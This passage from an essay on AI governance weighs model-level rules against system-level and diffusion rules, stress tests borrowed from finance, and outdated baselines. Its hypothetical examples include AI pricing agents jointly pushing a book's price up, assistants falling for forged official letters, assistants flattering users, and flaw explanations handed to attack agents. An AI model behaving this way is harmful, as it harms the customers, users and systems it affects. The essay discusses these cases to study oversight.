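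The most promising idea to borrow from finance may be a stress test of the whole system. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes exposing many financial firms' AI models to the same shock and measuring how similarly the models respond. Firms whose models were too alike would have to hold more capital. A version for chatbots could give every popular assistant the same difficult questions, count how often they all fail together, and weight the results by use. This would catch some shared flaws that separate tests miss, provided the testers thought of the right questions.

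### Rules about models and the effects of wide use

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly, in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, that regulators focus too much on models. Like Wilf-Townsend, they object that current rules mostly treat a model's abilities as fixed before release, and they describe three ways those abilities can grow afterwards. A user can let the model compute for longer, build it into a better system with tools, or combine it with something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. One small Qwen model, for example, matched much larger reasoning models when given enough extra computing per question.

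Some risks, called diffusion effects, arise when many people use AI and many systems interact. One dominant model can spread a subtle flaw everywhere it is used, and agents in linked markets can set off a chain of failures. Testing a single model can't predict either outcome, because both depend on how many copies are running and what they are connected to. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) raises a related objection to the EU's AI Act. If regulators define systemic risk by the computing power used in training, they may miss a small model embedded in a power grid and flag a huge one that few people use.

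Goemans and colleagues want regulators to supplement rules about models with rules for the systems built on them, the companies that provide them, the agents that act on people's behalf and the cloud services that run them. For instance, an agent might have an identity number so that people can trace what it did.

This case is convincing within its scope, but it is mostly about abilities, and a model can become more capable without its values changing. The discussion of wide use is the least developed part. It describes how harm could arise but doesn't measure any, and Goemans and colleagues say that even establishing the present state of these effects is difficult. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in what regulation targets, though they argue for adding to the rules on models, not replacing them.

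They raise and answer two objections. The first is that the underlying model still limits what any system built on it can do, so it remains the best place to intervene. They largely accept this, but reply that more people can gain dangerous abilities as ordinary models improve. The second is that the alternatives aren't ready. Rules for companies can lead to compliance only on paper, favour incumbents and fail to cover open models, while monitoring in the cloud may conflict with privacy law. They reply that starting to prepare only after the rules on models have failed would be worse.

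Rules about individual models can also limit the harm from wide use more than the paper suggests. A licence that caps each assistant's rate of flattery also caps the average rate across all of them, as long as the assistants don't change. Such rules fail when the harm comes from the number of copies or the way they interact, or when nobody has written a test for it.

### Failures that both kinds leave open

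Suppose every assistant on the market has had the same fault from the first day, such as trusting any document that looks official, and as a result falls for 2% of forged letters. Users can't avoid the fault by switching assistants, and no assistant has changed, so both terms of the Price equation are zero. The baseline used to review updates has the fault too, so an update that keeps it will pass.

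Total harm can still grow, because the equation tracks the average and leaves out growth in total use. If people show assistants three times as many forged letters next year and 2% still succeed, three times as many forgeries will succeed. Diversity rules help only if the base models make different errors, and a freeze makes matters worse by preventing repairs.

Systems with fixed values can also do harm together. For example, two shops that sell the same rare book might leave the pricing to AI agents. One agent always charges 1% less than its rival to win customers, and the other always charges 5% more because its shop has better reviews. The price rises by about 4% each time both agents update, so it doubles after 18 rounds. Neither agent has changed or gained users, and a licensing authority that tested them separately would approve both because each rule is reasonable by itself.

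In finance the same thing could happen faster and with more at stake. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that in a panic, AI systems may sell assets or withdraw money much more quickly than people would. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models linked AI agents and concludes that no amount of monitoring lowers the chance of an irreversible collapse, which depends on the hazard rate, the chance of collapse in a given period. At 1% a year, the chance over a century is 63%. This conclusion assumes that monitoring can't affect the hazard rate, which may be too pessimistic for failures that build up slowly. The paper also finds that firms spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to others.

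Requiring agents to ask a person before raising a price by more than 20% in a week would fix the bookshops' problem. This rule limits what the agents can do to each other. It wouldn't affect which agents the shops use or how those agents change, so it belongs to neither kind of safeguard.

Values that stay the same can also become wrong as circumstances change. An assistant that readily explains software flaws may be harmless when its users have to do the rest of the work themselves. If, a year later, they can pass its explanations to an agent that carries out the attack, the same answers do more damage. No comparison with the baseline will flag this, because the assistant still answers such questions at the same rate.

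Human standards change as well. Until 1973, American psychiatry's official manual listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. An assistant approved in 1970 and never changed since would still classify it as one, and would match its baseline. If its developer corrected this, a reviewer who only compared versions would record a large departure from approved behaviour.

Somebody therefore has to decide when the baseline is out of date. A regulator could give baselines an expiry date and require a new test against current standards. But a company that wanted a more flattering assistant could also say that standards had changed, and counting how often the assistant flatters people would not show whether the company was right.
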